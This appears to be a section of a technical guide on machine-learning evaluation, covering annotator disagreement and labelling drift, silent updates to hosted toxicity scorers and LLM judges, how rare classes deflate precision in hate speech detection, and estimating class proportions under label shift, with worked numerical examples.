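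The two main annotators of the German tweets agreed with themselves much more often than with each other. Labels matched on 81% of tweets that one person labelled twice, but on only 50% of tweets that both people labelled. In fewer than 3% of the tweets that both labelled, one person chose positive and the other negative, so they mostly disagreed about which tweets were neutral. When the researchers trained a separate classifier on each person's labels, the one trained on the more consistent annotator's labels was still improving when the data ran out, while the other's score peaked at 30,000 tweets. Collecting more labels from both people would not have fixed the combined classifier, because they were labelling to different standards.

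Merging collections can cause the same problem. The researchers had combined Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian tweets because the languages are hard to tell apart on Twitter, and the score of the combined classifier rose and fell erratically. Eleven people had labelled the Serbian tweets, with an inter-annotator agreement of 0.329. One person had labelled all the Croatian and Bosnian tweets, with a self-agreement of 0.781 for Croatian and 0.722 for Bosnian. A classifier trained on Croatian alone scored 0.590, compared with 0.465 for the combined one.

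In Portuguese, the score peaked at 0.394 after 50,000 tweets and then dropped sharply. The researchers read the next 10,000 tweets and found many angry reactions to austerity measures that the Portuguese government had approved in early November 2013. The score returned to about its earlier peak only after another 100,000 tweets. The timing makes the new topic a likely cause, and a higher share of negative tweets may have contributed. But with only one annotator, it is impossible to rule out that this person's standard also changed during the crisis. The annotator's self-agreement of 0.609 would reflect such a change only if the annotator labelled many of the repeated tweets once before November and once after.

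### A general model on environmental tweets

Mozetič and colleagues also tested how much the subject of the training tweets matters. They took the general English classifier, trained on about 87,000 tweets, and applied it to tweets about topics such as climate change and fracking. They compared it with a classifier trained on about 20,000 of these environmental tweets:

| Training tweets | Alpha | Accuracy |
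|---|---|---|
| General English | 0.243 | 60.4% |
| Environmental | 0.397 | 55.6% |

The smaller but more relevant training set gave clearly better results by alpha but worse results by accuracy. Close to 60% of the environmental tweets were neutral, so labelling every tweet "neutral" would have given about the same accuracy as the general model. Mozetič and colleagues conclude that accuracy is misleading for this task.

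Factors other than domain change could also explain the general model's low alpha. The two training sets differed in labels as well as subject, and the environmental model had an advantage because it was tested against labels from the same project as its training labels. The two models were also different variants of the support vector machine.

The researchers sampled the environmental training set only in the first phase of collection. Its average sentiment was −0.137 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with +0.015 for the more than three million tweets they ran the classifier on. The difference suggests label shift, but the second figure comes from the classifier's predictions, so its errors could account for part of the difference.

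### How labelling standards change

The German annotators disagreed with each other, whereas labelling drift is a difference between earlier and later labels. Someone comparing an old score with a new one may therefore not notice that the labelling standard has changed.

New staff can change how data is labelled. A practitioner interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* pointed out that one person may describe a temperature as hot and another as mild, so replacing one with the other changes the labels unless the instructions define "hot". Another practitioner described losing a lot of usable data after a change of procedure. The paper recommends that companies define a way to convert old labels to the new standard whenever they make such a change.

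Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020), in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, a guide based on a workshop of more than 30 project managers at Bloomberg, distinguish two kinds of revision to a labelling guideline. An update clarifies a rule and leaves old labels valid, while a modification changes or contradicts a rule and can make them wrong. Adding "the router has a red light" to the telephone company's examples of faults is an update. Moving requests for refunds after an outage from "fault" to "billing" is a modification, and someone has to relabel the old requests or discard them. Tseng and colleagues recommend recording the date each change takes effect, so that the company can find the labels it affects.

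Fatigue can change labels within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling project who passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. They looked for people with large falls, so some of these falls may be due to chance, but the finding still suggests that attention checks can miss a decline.

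Agreement can also depend on how far apart in time annotators label the same tweet. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within the same minute, and 33 points less for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. This difference probably overstates the effect of time. People who label a tweet in the same minute may be sitting together and discussing it, and the longest delays came in later batches, which could differ in other ways.

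Experience can change an annotator's standard too. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored how subjective 250 texts were and later scored them again. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. Both had apparently moved towards a shared standard. However, the researchers had deliberately included texts with large initial disagreements, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme on a second attempt by chance alone.

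A change can affect one part of a labelling task and not another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied one reader who divided myths into segments and named each segment's function, then repeated the work months later. The reader put the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different names. Checking only the boundaries would have suggested that the reader's standard had not changed.

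### The blind relabelling test

Relabelling old texts with their dates hidden, as suggested for the vaccine tweets, measures labelling drift directly. A company can do it in six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of old texts from the held-out set, with their original labels, and a random sample of recent texts.
2. Remove dates, original labels and the classifier's answers. Give every text a new identifier and shuffle the two samples together.
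3. Have the current annotators label all the texts under the current guideline.
4. Compare the new labels of the old texts with their original labels, and count the changes in each direction.
5. Compare the share of changed labels with the normal rate of disagreement when the company first labelled the texts.
6. Score the existing classifier on the old texts with each set of labels, and on the recent texts.

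Annotators may become tired or stricter during the job, and shuffling the texts makes such changes affect old and recent ones about equally. The mix of categories can also influence the labels. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* cites evidence that a category's share of a sample affects how readily people assign that category. So if cancellations make up 5% of normal traffic, a test sample with 40% cancellations could produce unusual labels.

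The normal rate of disagreement is often high. In the English tweet collection, two labels from the same person matched on 78% of tweets, and labels from different people matched on 68%. The project on annoying sentences included hidden repeats of 80 sentences within a single labelling job, and its two annotators kept their original label for 61 and 67 of them. If a company found that 25% of its old labels had changed, it could not call this drift without knowing the normal rate for its own task. If nobody labelled the old texts twice, two current annotators can label the sample independently, and their disagreement gives a rough estimate of that rate.

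Suppose the telephone company relabels 400 old messages. When it first labelled such messages, two annotators chose the same label 88% of the time, but the new labels match the original ones on only 76%. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Of the 96 changed labels, 60 went from "fault" to "billing" and six went the other way. Ordinary inconsistency would produce similar numbers in both directions, so the annotators have probably begun to apply a different rule. The classifier's accuracy is as follows:

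| Messages | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | 85% |
| Old | New | 74% |
| Recent | New | 72% |

Accuracy appears to have fallen by 13 points, from 85% to 72%. Changing only the labels on the old messages lowers it by 11 points, so changes in the messages account for at most two points, which could easily be due to chance. If the company prefers the new rule, it may be able to use the 60 messages to work out how to convert the rest of the old labels, for example if nearly all 60 ask for a refund after an outage.

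Concept shift can also change the labels annotators give to old messages when they can't see the dates. As with the vaccine tweets, showing annotators the dates of the messages whose labels changed helps to distinguish concept shift from labelling drift.

Companies can watch for drift continuously by hiding items with agreed answers among the normal work. Tseng and colleagues recommend that these make up at least 5% of all items and that the company keep replacing them. But keeping some of the same items for months helps measure drift, because a change in the score could otherwise come from easier or harder questions.

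### Whether agreement limits accuracy

Mozetič and colleagues' main hypothesis is that inter-annotator agreement sets an approximate upper limit on a classifier's score. The Polish collection fits this well. The classifier's score stopped rising at 0.536 after 150,000 tweets, just below the annotators' agreement of 0.571. The Slovenian score peaked at 0.459, where the annotators' agreement was 0.485.

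Mozetič and colleagues could compare the classifier's score with the annotators' agreement for 11 collections, and the classifier scored higher in five. In three of the five, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. One of these was a set of tweets about stocks in the Dow Jones index, where the classifier scored 0.475 and the annotators 0.438. When the annotators later labelled many more tweets twice, their agreement rose to 0.482, so the first estimate may have been too low. The classifier's lead was clear in the other two collections, which were German, at 0.425 against 0.344, and Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian combined. The researchers consider agreement below 0.4 too low to be a useful limit on the classifier's score.

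A classifier's measured accuracy can also exceed annotator agreement for a mathematical reason. If two annotators answer a yes/no question and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A perfect classifier would match either annotator's labels 90% of the time. A similar effect could explain the German result. If one annotator uses "neutral" often and the other rarely, a classifier whose use of it falls between theirs can agree with each more often than they agree with each other.

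Agreement does limit how accurate the annotators themselves can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a bound for any number of annotators K, assuming that one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right:

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all K² pairs, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves)

For the two annotators above, the bound is √((1 + 1 + 0.82 + 0.82) / 4), or 95%. With ten annotators who agree equally often, it falls to 92%, closer to their true accuracy of 90%. A classifier with a true accuracy above the bound would be more accurate than the average annotator.

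Classifiers sometimes agree with people better than people agree with one another. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) treated a RoBERTa classifier as an additional annotator. For one of the qualities being labelled in students' writing, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.68 among the human annotators to 0.73 with the classifier included. For two other qualities, it fell slightly.

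A score above the expected limit can also mean the test is faulty, and *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats it as a warning. The limit may be too low, test labels may have leaked into training, or the researchers may have calculated the limit and the score using different procedures. To avoid using the same labels twice, the paper's method estimates the limit from half of each text's annotators and scores the classifier against the other half.

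For diagnosis, a change in agreement between annotators is often more informative than the level of agreement. Suppose a yes/no classifier is right 95% of the time, and it and the annotators all make errors independently. If 90% of the labels are correct, the classifier's measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. If hurried annotators later get only 80% right, measured accuracy falls to 77%, although the classifier has not changed. Agreement between two annotators would fall from 82% to 68%, so a company that labels some texts twice in both periods can detect the problem.

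## Toxicity scores from an interface that was retrained

Many researchers and companies now use a model instead of people to label texts. Often another company runs that model and can retrain it without telling them, causing labelling drift even without human annotators. The best-documented case is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. A user's software sends it a text and receives a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion.

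Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent Perspective texts that it had scored years before. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each cut into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to language models to see how often the models continue them with something toxic. The collection's creators published Perspective's scores in 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same prompts again in February 2023:

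| | Published scores | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts (score above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Other prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The number of toxic prompts fell 46% by these counts, although the paper gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts were no longer toxic, and only 232 had become toxic.

Many of the largest changes look like corrections. "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores for some prompts with obvious swear words rose by more than 0.6. Jigsaw also had good reasons to retrain. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares the first version of the toxicity model with the fifth and reports that the first did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

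Users often could not tell when the model had changed. Jigsaw announced some updates but said it could not announce them all, and it did not let users call earlier versions. *Debiasing should be Good and Bad* (2023) reports the same problem from another team, whose results changed when they repeated a test after an update.

### A ranking with scores from different dates

A comparison can easily mix old and new scores. HELM, a public benchmark, ranks language models partly by toxicity. Each model continues 1,000 of the prompts, and Perspective scores the results. By early 2023 HELM covered 37 models, added over about six months. In April, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored continuations.

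The share of toxic continuations changed for only 13 models, but 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because others overtook it. The score changes were small, and the least toxic models were hardly affected. Further down the ranking, the models were so close together that a difference of one or two points could move a model many places.

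Papers that copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers have the same problem. The paper that introduced UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, copied scores this way. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods' outputs, UDDIA's main toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the older methods than it had in the original comparison.

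### A hosted model as judge and as classifier

A hosted model can make a classifier's accuracy appear to fall in two ways. The first can happen when the model supplies the labels used to measure the classifier. Suppose a company has a classifier that reproduces the published toxicity labels perfectly. Measured against the labels from 2023, the unchanged classifier's F1 on the same prompts falls from 1.00 to 0.68, because about 10,300 of the 21,744 prompts it flags now count as false alarms.

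In the second case, the hosted model is the classifier. Suppose a newspaper uses Perspective to hold back comments that score above 0.5. If its comments resembled these prompts, the old version would have held back 22% of them and the new one 12%. The editors might conclude that their readers had become more polite. If their moderators still considered many of the released comments toxic, the editors would also see recall fall and might blame a change in how people write.

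Moving the threshold would not bring back the old labels. In the published scores, the football prompt scored 0.87 and one of the prompts with a swear word scored 0.11. In 2023 they scored 0.01 and 0.89, so any threshold low enough to flag the first now flags the second too. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish this kind of change from two others:

| Change | Effect on the scores | Remedy |
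|---|---|---|
| Origin | All scores move up or down, but the order of the texts stays the same | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| Order | Some texts change places | Score the old texts again |
| Resolution | Most texts get the same score | Do not use the new version for this task |

In one study, successive versions of three language models scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores than Qwen 3.5, mostly by a constant amount. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals an identical score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were not in its predecessor's top 30%. Its average score was also higher, so anyone who checked only the average would have thought it was just more lenient. The same model could still tell good from bad when it scored code reviews, so a company has to test a new version on the task it uses the model for.

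### How much language models change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence of change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

GPT-4's drop in accuracy depends heavily on the test set. The June version called almost every number composite, and half the numbers in the test were prime. If only 10% had been prime, the same behaviour would have scored about 90%. The two versions were also available under separate names, so the study shows that versions differ, but not whether a model changes while its name stays the same.

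Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found almost no change on tasks closer to text classification. They had GPT-4 do 14 social science annotation tasks in April 2023 and again in November, and compared its labels with human ones. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points and F1 by 0.022.

These results are compatible, because an average can stay stable while many individual answers change. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on a medical exam fell by 0.8 points between versions, although 27.9% of its answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Pangakis and Wolken report only averages, so we can't tell how many individual labels changed in their study.

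Later studies found that a new version of a model does not always score text better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of language models that score essays. Agreement with human scores rose after two updates and fell after two, and the result for the fifth was inconclusive.

There is also evidence of unannounced changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes sending 3,121 fixed texts repeatedly to OpenAI's moderation service and several language models in summer 2025. It found both announced and unannounced changes. In *QuantiBias* (2026), researchers had a Gemini model label 150 answers and repeat the job a day later. Its labels changed, although the researchers had altered nothing. Claude, doing the same job, made the same main decision on 95.3% of the answers.

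Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how common such changes are. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 models, none of them among the 19 from OpenAI. All but three of the changes involved open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same because anyone can download them.

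This check costs about 14 cents a year for each model, but only 23% of the hosted models on one large marketplace return the probabilities it needs. It also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software at the provider, and it does not show whether any labels would change. A company can best use it to decide when to run a fuller test.

### Rescoring frozen texts on a schedule

The fuller test needs a frozen test set, a fixed set of old labelled texts that the company keeps unchanged. It sends these texts to the hosted model on a schedule, for example every week, and after every announced update. It then compares the answers text by text:

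changed share = frozen texts with a different answer / all frozen texts

A changed score on identical text cannot come from a shift in the text, but it can come from chance, because a hosted model may answer the same request differently from one minute to the next. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a provider processes many users' requests together and on different machines, which slightly alters the calculation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends measuring this noise with a "null test" that compares two samples from the same model. On an opinion survey, for example, GPT-3.5's answers differed between samples on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

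If the share of texts with changed results is larger than noise would explain, that is a reason to read the affected texts. *RADE* (2026), which proposes the same measure for updates to language-model systems, stresses that a high share doesn't necessarily indicate a failure, because an update may correct mistakes. A reader checking the texts would have accepted many of Perspective's changes.

Using the same texts each time also makes small changes easier to detect. If a company measures an accuracy of about 85% on two different random samples of 500 texts, the difference between the two results has a standard error of 2.3 points. If it instead tests the same 500 texts twice, and 20 answers go from right to wrong while 10 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by two points with a standard error of 1.1.

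With each run, the company should store the date, the exact version, the instructions, the settings and the complete output. A model's name does not always identify its version. The name of OpenAI's moderation service, for example, ends in "latest", and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model behind it may change. The complete output matters because a change of format can look like a change of label. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in a set format, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter. A program searching for lower-case "yes" would have missed nearly every "Yes".

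The frozen texts should be a random sample of ordinary traffic. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4 was clearly stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set that included specially selected good and flawed proposals, but on the wider collection the difference was about a third as large and could have been due to chance. The company should also add a newer set from time to time, since a model can change on topics the old texts don't cover.

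### Telling a changed judge from a changed classifier

If the frozen texts have human labels, the same test shows whether the judge or the classifier changed. Suppose the telephone company uses a hosted language model to label a random sample of messages each month, and its classifier's measured accuracy has fallen from 88% to 79%. It runs both models again on 500 frozen messages:

| Agreement on the frozen messages | At launch | Now |
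|---|---|---|
| Classifier and human labels | 86% | 86% |
| Judge and human labels | 92% | 83% |
| Classifier and judge | 88% | 79% |

The classifier still gives the same answers, but the judge now agrees less often with the human labels. The whole nine-point fall also appears on unchanged messages, so the company has no reason to retrain the classifier. If the first row had fallen and the second had stayed the same, the classifier would have changed, which could happen if it was also a hosted model or if someone had deployed the wrong version. If all three rows had stayed the same, the company would look for the cause in the new messages or in chance.

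Human labels are essential here because two models can give the same wrong answer. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and describe researchers using it both to label training data and to evaluate the resulting models. A classifier that had learned Perspective's mistakes would score well in such an evaluation.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) automates this comparison for companies that monitor a system continuously. The judge regularly rescores a few fixed texts that humans have labeled, and an alarm sounds if the gap between its scores and the human labels changes. Apart from chance, only a change in the judge can set off this alarm. A second alarm monitors the judge's scores on new output.

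Frequent testing causes many false alarms if each test has its own 5% error rate. With 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Li found that a common method, which repeats the test after every new result, gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1 and grows when a rescored text supports the bet. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often someone checks. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs where Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 110 of 120 runs where Li gave the judge stricter instructions. If both alarms go off close together, the method attributes the change to the judge,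 because a changed judge makes the other alarm unreliable. The system may have changed too, so the company still has to check it separately.

These tests will no longer be possible with Perspective once it closes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will close on 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will allow some comparisons after that date. Before then, users who still have access can score their own frozen texts with both Perspective and the tool they will replace it with. Otherwise, if the new tool flags more or fewer comments in January, they will find it hard to tell whether the comments have changed or the difference comes only from the tool.

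## Hate speech detectors on one ordinary day of Twitter

Newspapers and platforms that used Perspective now need another detector, and many will choose one by its published scores. Those scores usually come from datasets with far more hate speech than ordinary traffic. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, for example, about a third of the tweets were hateful. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead tested publicly available detectors on a random sample of tweets.

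They drew 240,000 tweets from everything posted on 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet. On average only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, or about 140 in every 20,000. The researchers compared the detectors' average precision, a summary of precision over all possible thresholds, on three kinds of data:

| Test data | Average precision |
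|---|---|
| Functional tests (short sentences, each written to test a particular ability) | 87.2% |
| Academic datasets | 40% |
| Random tweets from one day | 9.4% |

Average precision falls when hateful texts become rarer, even if a detector is just as good at telling them from other texts. This result may therefore look like a more severe case of domain change than it is. The effect of rarity is easiest to see with ordinary precision.

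### Precision when hateful tweets are rare

Take a detector that gives the right answer for 94% of hateful tweets and 94% of other tweets. Here are its results on two sets of 100,000 tweets:

| | Half hateful | 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 50,000 | 700 |
| Hateful tweets flagged | 47,000 | 658 |
| Other tweets flagged | 3,000 | 5,958 |
| Precision | 94% | 9.9% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
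| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |

The detector makes mistakes at the same rate on both sets. Precision collapses on the second because 6% of 99,300 tweets is a much larger number than 94% of 700. If π is the prevalence, meaning the share of texts that are hateful, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

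Accuracy stays at 94% even though most of the flagged tweets are not hateful. Halving the false positive rate to 3% would raise precision only to 18%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7% for half of the flagged tweets to be hateful.

### Why average precision also depends on prevalence

To calculate average precision, an evaluator sorts the texts from highest to lowest score. At each hateful text, the evaluator calculates the precision of the list up to and including that text. Average precision is the mean of these values.

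Suppose the order is hateful, other, hateful, hateful, other, other. Precision at the three hateful texts is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which averages 81%. If ten texts with the same score replace each of the other texts, precision becomes 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, and the average falls to 47%. AUC is 7/9 in both cases, because a hateful text is just as likely as before to rank above a non-hateful one.

A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 on any data, but its average precision equals the prevalence of the positive class (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). If 0.7% of tweets are hateful, a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.7%, so 9.4% is about 13 times the chance level. On a functional test with 70% hateful sentences, chance would be 70%, so 87.2% would be only about 1.25 times the chance level.

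A larger invented example shows how much of the gap prevalence could explain. The second column gives the share of non-hateful texts that a detector has wrongly flagged by the time it has found a given share of the hateful ones. The last two columns give precision at that point:

| Hateful texts found | Other texts flagged | Precision, 10% hateful | Precision, 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 82% | 22% |
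| 40% | 4% | 53% | 7% |
| 60% | 12% | 36% | 3% |
| 80% | 30% | 23% | 2% |
| 100% | 80% | 12% | 1% |
| Average | | 41% | 7% |

The average of the five rows approximates average precision. It falls from 41% to 7%, slightly more than the reported fall from 40% to 9.4%, even though this detector separates the classes equally well in both columns. The size of the reported gap alone is therefore no evidence that detectors are worse at recognising hate speech in ordinary tweets. Prevalence may not explain the whole reported gap, however, because the reported figures are averages over many detectors and languages, and the size of the fall also depends on how common hate speech was in each academic test set.

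When the positive class is rare, average precision depends mostly on the highest-ranked items. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs that search for a type of gene, on a dataset where only 0.8% of the candidates were real. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, and MiRFinder's was 0.772. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision, was 5.4% for RNAmicro and 10.6% for MiRFinder. A few hundred false candidates near the top hardly affect AUC when there are 13,444 false candidates overall, but they can greatly reduce precision because there are only 111 real genes.

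### Offensive tweets and unfamiliar targets

Many of the non-hateful tweets that hate speech detectors rank near the top are offensive. Tonneau and colleagues found that the models had difficulty telling hateful tweets from merely offensive ones. An insult to a referee can contain the same swear words as an attack on an ethnic group, but only the second is hate speech.

Suppose a detector flags half of the tweets that are offensive but not hateful, and only 1% of those that are neither. If 10% of non-hateful tweets are offensive, the false positive rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.01 × 90%, or 5.9%, and offensive tweets account for 85% of the false alarms. If 20% are offensive, the false positive rate is 10.8%. A detector can therefore raise more false alarms on one platform than on another just because the first platform's users swear more.

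The second cause that Tonneau and colleagues identify is a mismatch in target groups. Academic datasets do not always concentrate on the groups that people attacked most often in the random sample. A detector trained mainly on abuse of some groups may not recognise the words people use against others. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a related bias in existing datasets, based on where the users who posted the tweets lived. English datasets heavily overrepresented tweets from the United States and the United Kingdom relative to those countries' share of English-speaking users. A slur that is common only in Nigeria may hardly appear in such data.

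Different definitions of hate speech could also contribute. The English academic data comes from *English Hate Speech Superset*, which merges 338,072 posts from the public datasets its creators had found by April 2024. The original datasets used different labels, which the creators converted to "hateful" or "not hateful", so some posts may count as hateful in the merged data but not under the guideline for the random tweets. Duplicates or prolific authors may also inflate academic scores, as they did for the detector with a reported 94% F1.

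Errors in the new labels matter too when a class is this rare. If the final labels wrongly called three in every 1,000 non-hateful tweets hateful, a sample of 20,000 would contain about 60 such errors. They would be among the 140 or so tweets labelled hateful in an average sample of that size, and a perfect detector would be scored as missing them.

### Dividing the gap between the causes

The effect of prevalence is the easiest to separate. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give a formula for the precision a classifier would have at another prevalence. If π is the prevalence in the test set and π₀ is the prevalence of interest, then

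adjusted precision = true positives / (true positives + w × false positives)

w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

For a test set with 10% hateful texts and a target prevalence of 0.7%, w is 15.8, so each false alarm counts almost 16 times. Averaging the adjusted precision over the ranking gives an adjusted average precision. Siblini and colleagues compared this with a slower method that repeatedly deletes random examples until the test set has the desired prevalence. On credit card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, the two methods gave almost the same results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies the same correction to F1.

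An evaluator with a detector's score for every text can then replace one class at a time. Here are possible results for one detector, again invented:

| Hateful texts | Other texts | Prevalence | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Academic | 10% | 41% |
| Academic | Academic | adjusted to 0.7% | 7% |
| Academic | Random day | adjusted to 0.7% | 14% |
| Random day | Random day | 0.7% | 9% |

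The score falls by 32 points in total. The change in prevalence lowers it by 34, the change in non-hateful texts raises it by seven, and the change in hateful texts lowers it by five. The seven-point rise is plausible because researchers often collect academic data by searching for abusive words, whereas most random tweets look nothing like hate speech. Replacing the hateful texts before the non-hateful ones could give somewhat different figures, so the evaluator should try both orders.

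To measure the effect of offensive tweets, the evaluator can remove them from the random sample and recalculate the last row at the same prevalence. The evaluator can also weight the hateful tweets so that each target group has the same share as in the academic data. If average precision rises, the mismatch had lowered it. An average sample has only about 140 hateful tweets, so some groups will have too few for a reliable answer. Relabelling a sample of the academic posts under the new guideline would show how much of the gap comes from different definitions.

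### Estimating class proportions without labels

These calculations require the prevalence in production, which a company often doesn't know. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate it from a classifier's predictions on unlabelled data. In the paper's example, a model is trained on X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. In January it suddenly diagnoses pneumonia in 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know how many actually have it.

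Let q be the unknown share of hateful tweets. The detector flags some hateful tweets correctly and some other tweets wrongly, so

flagged share = recall × q + false positive rate × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives

q = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The company can measure recall and the false positive rate on old held-out texts, and it needs no labels to measure the flagged share on new ones. The detector that was right on 94% of each class flagged 6.6% of the random tweets. The estimated share of hate speech is therefore (0.066 − 0.06) / (0.94 − 0.06), or about 0.7%, which is correct. Using the flagged share itself as the estimate would have given 6.6%, more than nine times too high.

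With more than two classes, there is one such equation for each answer the classifier can give. The company uses old labelled texts to work out how often each class receives each answer, then solves the equations together. Every class that occurs in production must also occur in the old data, and the classifier's answers must differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise, but only a useless one, whose recall equals its false positive rate, makes the calculation impossible.

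Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a similar estimator in 1966 for correcting the results of screening tests. Their contributions include error bounds and experiments showing that the method works with high-dimensional data such as images.

### When the texts within a class change

The method assumes label shift, which means that the proportions of the classes can change but the distribution of texts within each class stays the same. Recall and the false positive rate can be relied on to stay the same on new text only if this holds. It doesn't hold for either class when moving from academic data to HateDay. The hateful tweets in HateDay attack different groups, which can change recall, and the other tweets contain a different mix of offensive and neutral ones, which can change the false positive rate.

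Small changes matter a great deal when the class is rare. Suppose the true share of hateful tweets is 0.7% and recall is still 94%, but the false positive rate on new tweets is no longer exactly the 6% that the company measured on old ones:

| False positive rate on new tweets | Flagged share | Estimated share of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6% | −0.4% |
| 6% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| 7% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

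A difference of one point makes the estimate either more than twice the true value or negative. The company would notice a negative estimate because it is impossible, but it could miss the other error because 1.8% looks reasonable.

Chance can cause errors of the same size. If the company measured the false positive rate on 1,000 non-hateful texts, that rate has a standard error of 0.75 points. The estimated share then has a standard error of about 0.85 points, which is larger than the share itself. Reducing the share's standard error to 0.09 points would take 100,000 labelled non-hateful texts. Labelling 10,000 random new tweets would measure the share about as precisely, without assuming anything about the texts within each class.

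The method is much more useful for common classes. In the telephone company's example, the classifier had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2.1%. If cancellations rose to 20% of messages, the classifier would flag 17.7% of messages, and the formula would give 20%. If the false positive rate also rose by one percentage point, the estimate would be 21%, which is still accurate enough to plan staffing.

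González and colleagues tested this formula and several related methods on Amazon reviews of books and electronics, estimating the share of positive reviews. When they changed only the class proportions, by 50 points, counting the classifier's answers gave an average error of 16.7 points. The formula reduced this to 8.9 points, and SLD, which repeatedly updates the predicted probabilities and the class proportions until they are consistent, to 2.4. The formula's largest errors came from training sets in which one class made up only 2% of the reviews, where recall or the false positive rate is hard to measure.

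The order of the methods reversed when the texts changed but the class proportions did not. Classifiers were trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books, with half the reviews positive in both sets. Simple counting was wrong by 10.7 points on average, the formula by 14.7 and SLD by 20.0. The corrections adjusted for a change in class proportions when the subject had changed instead.

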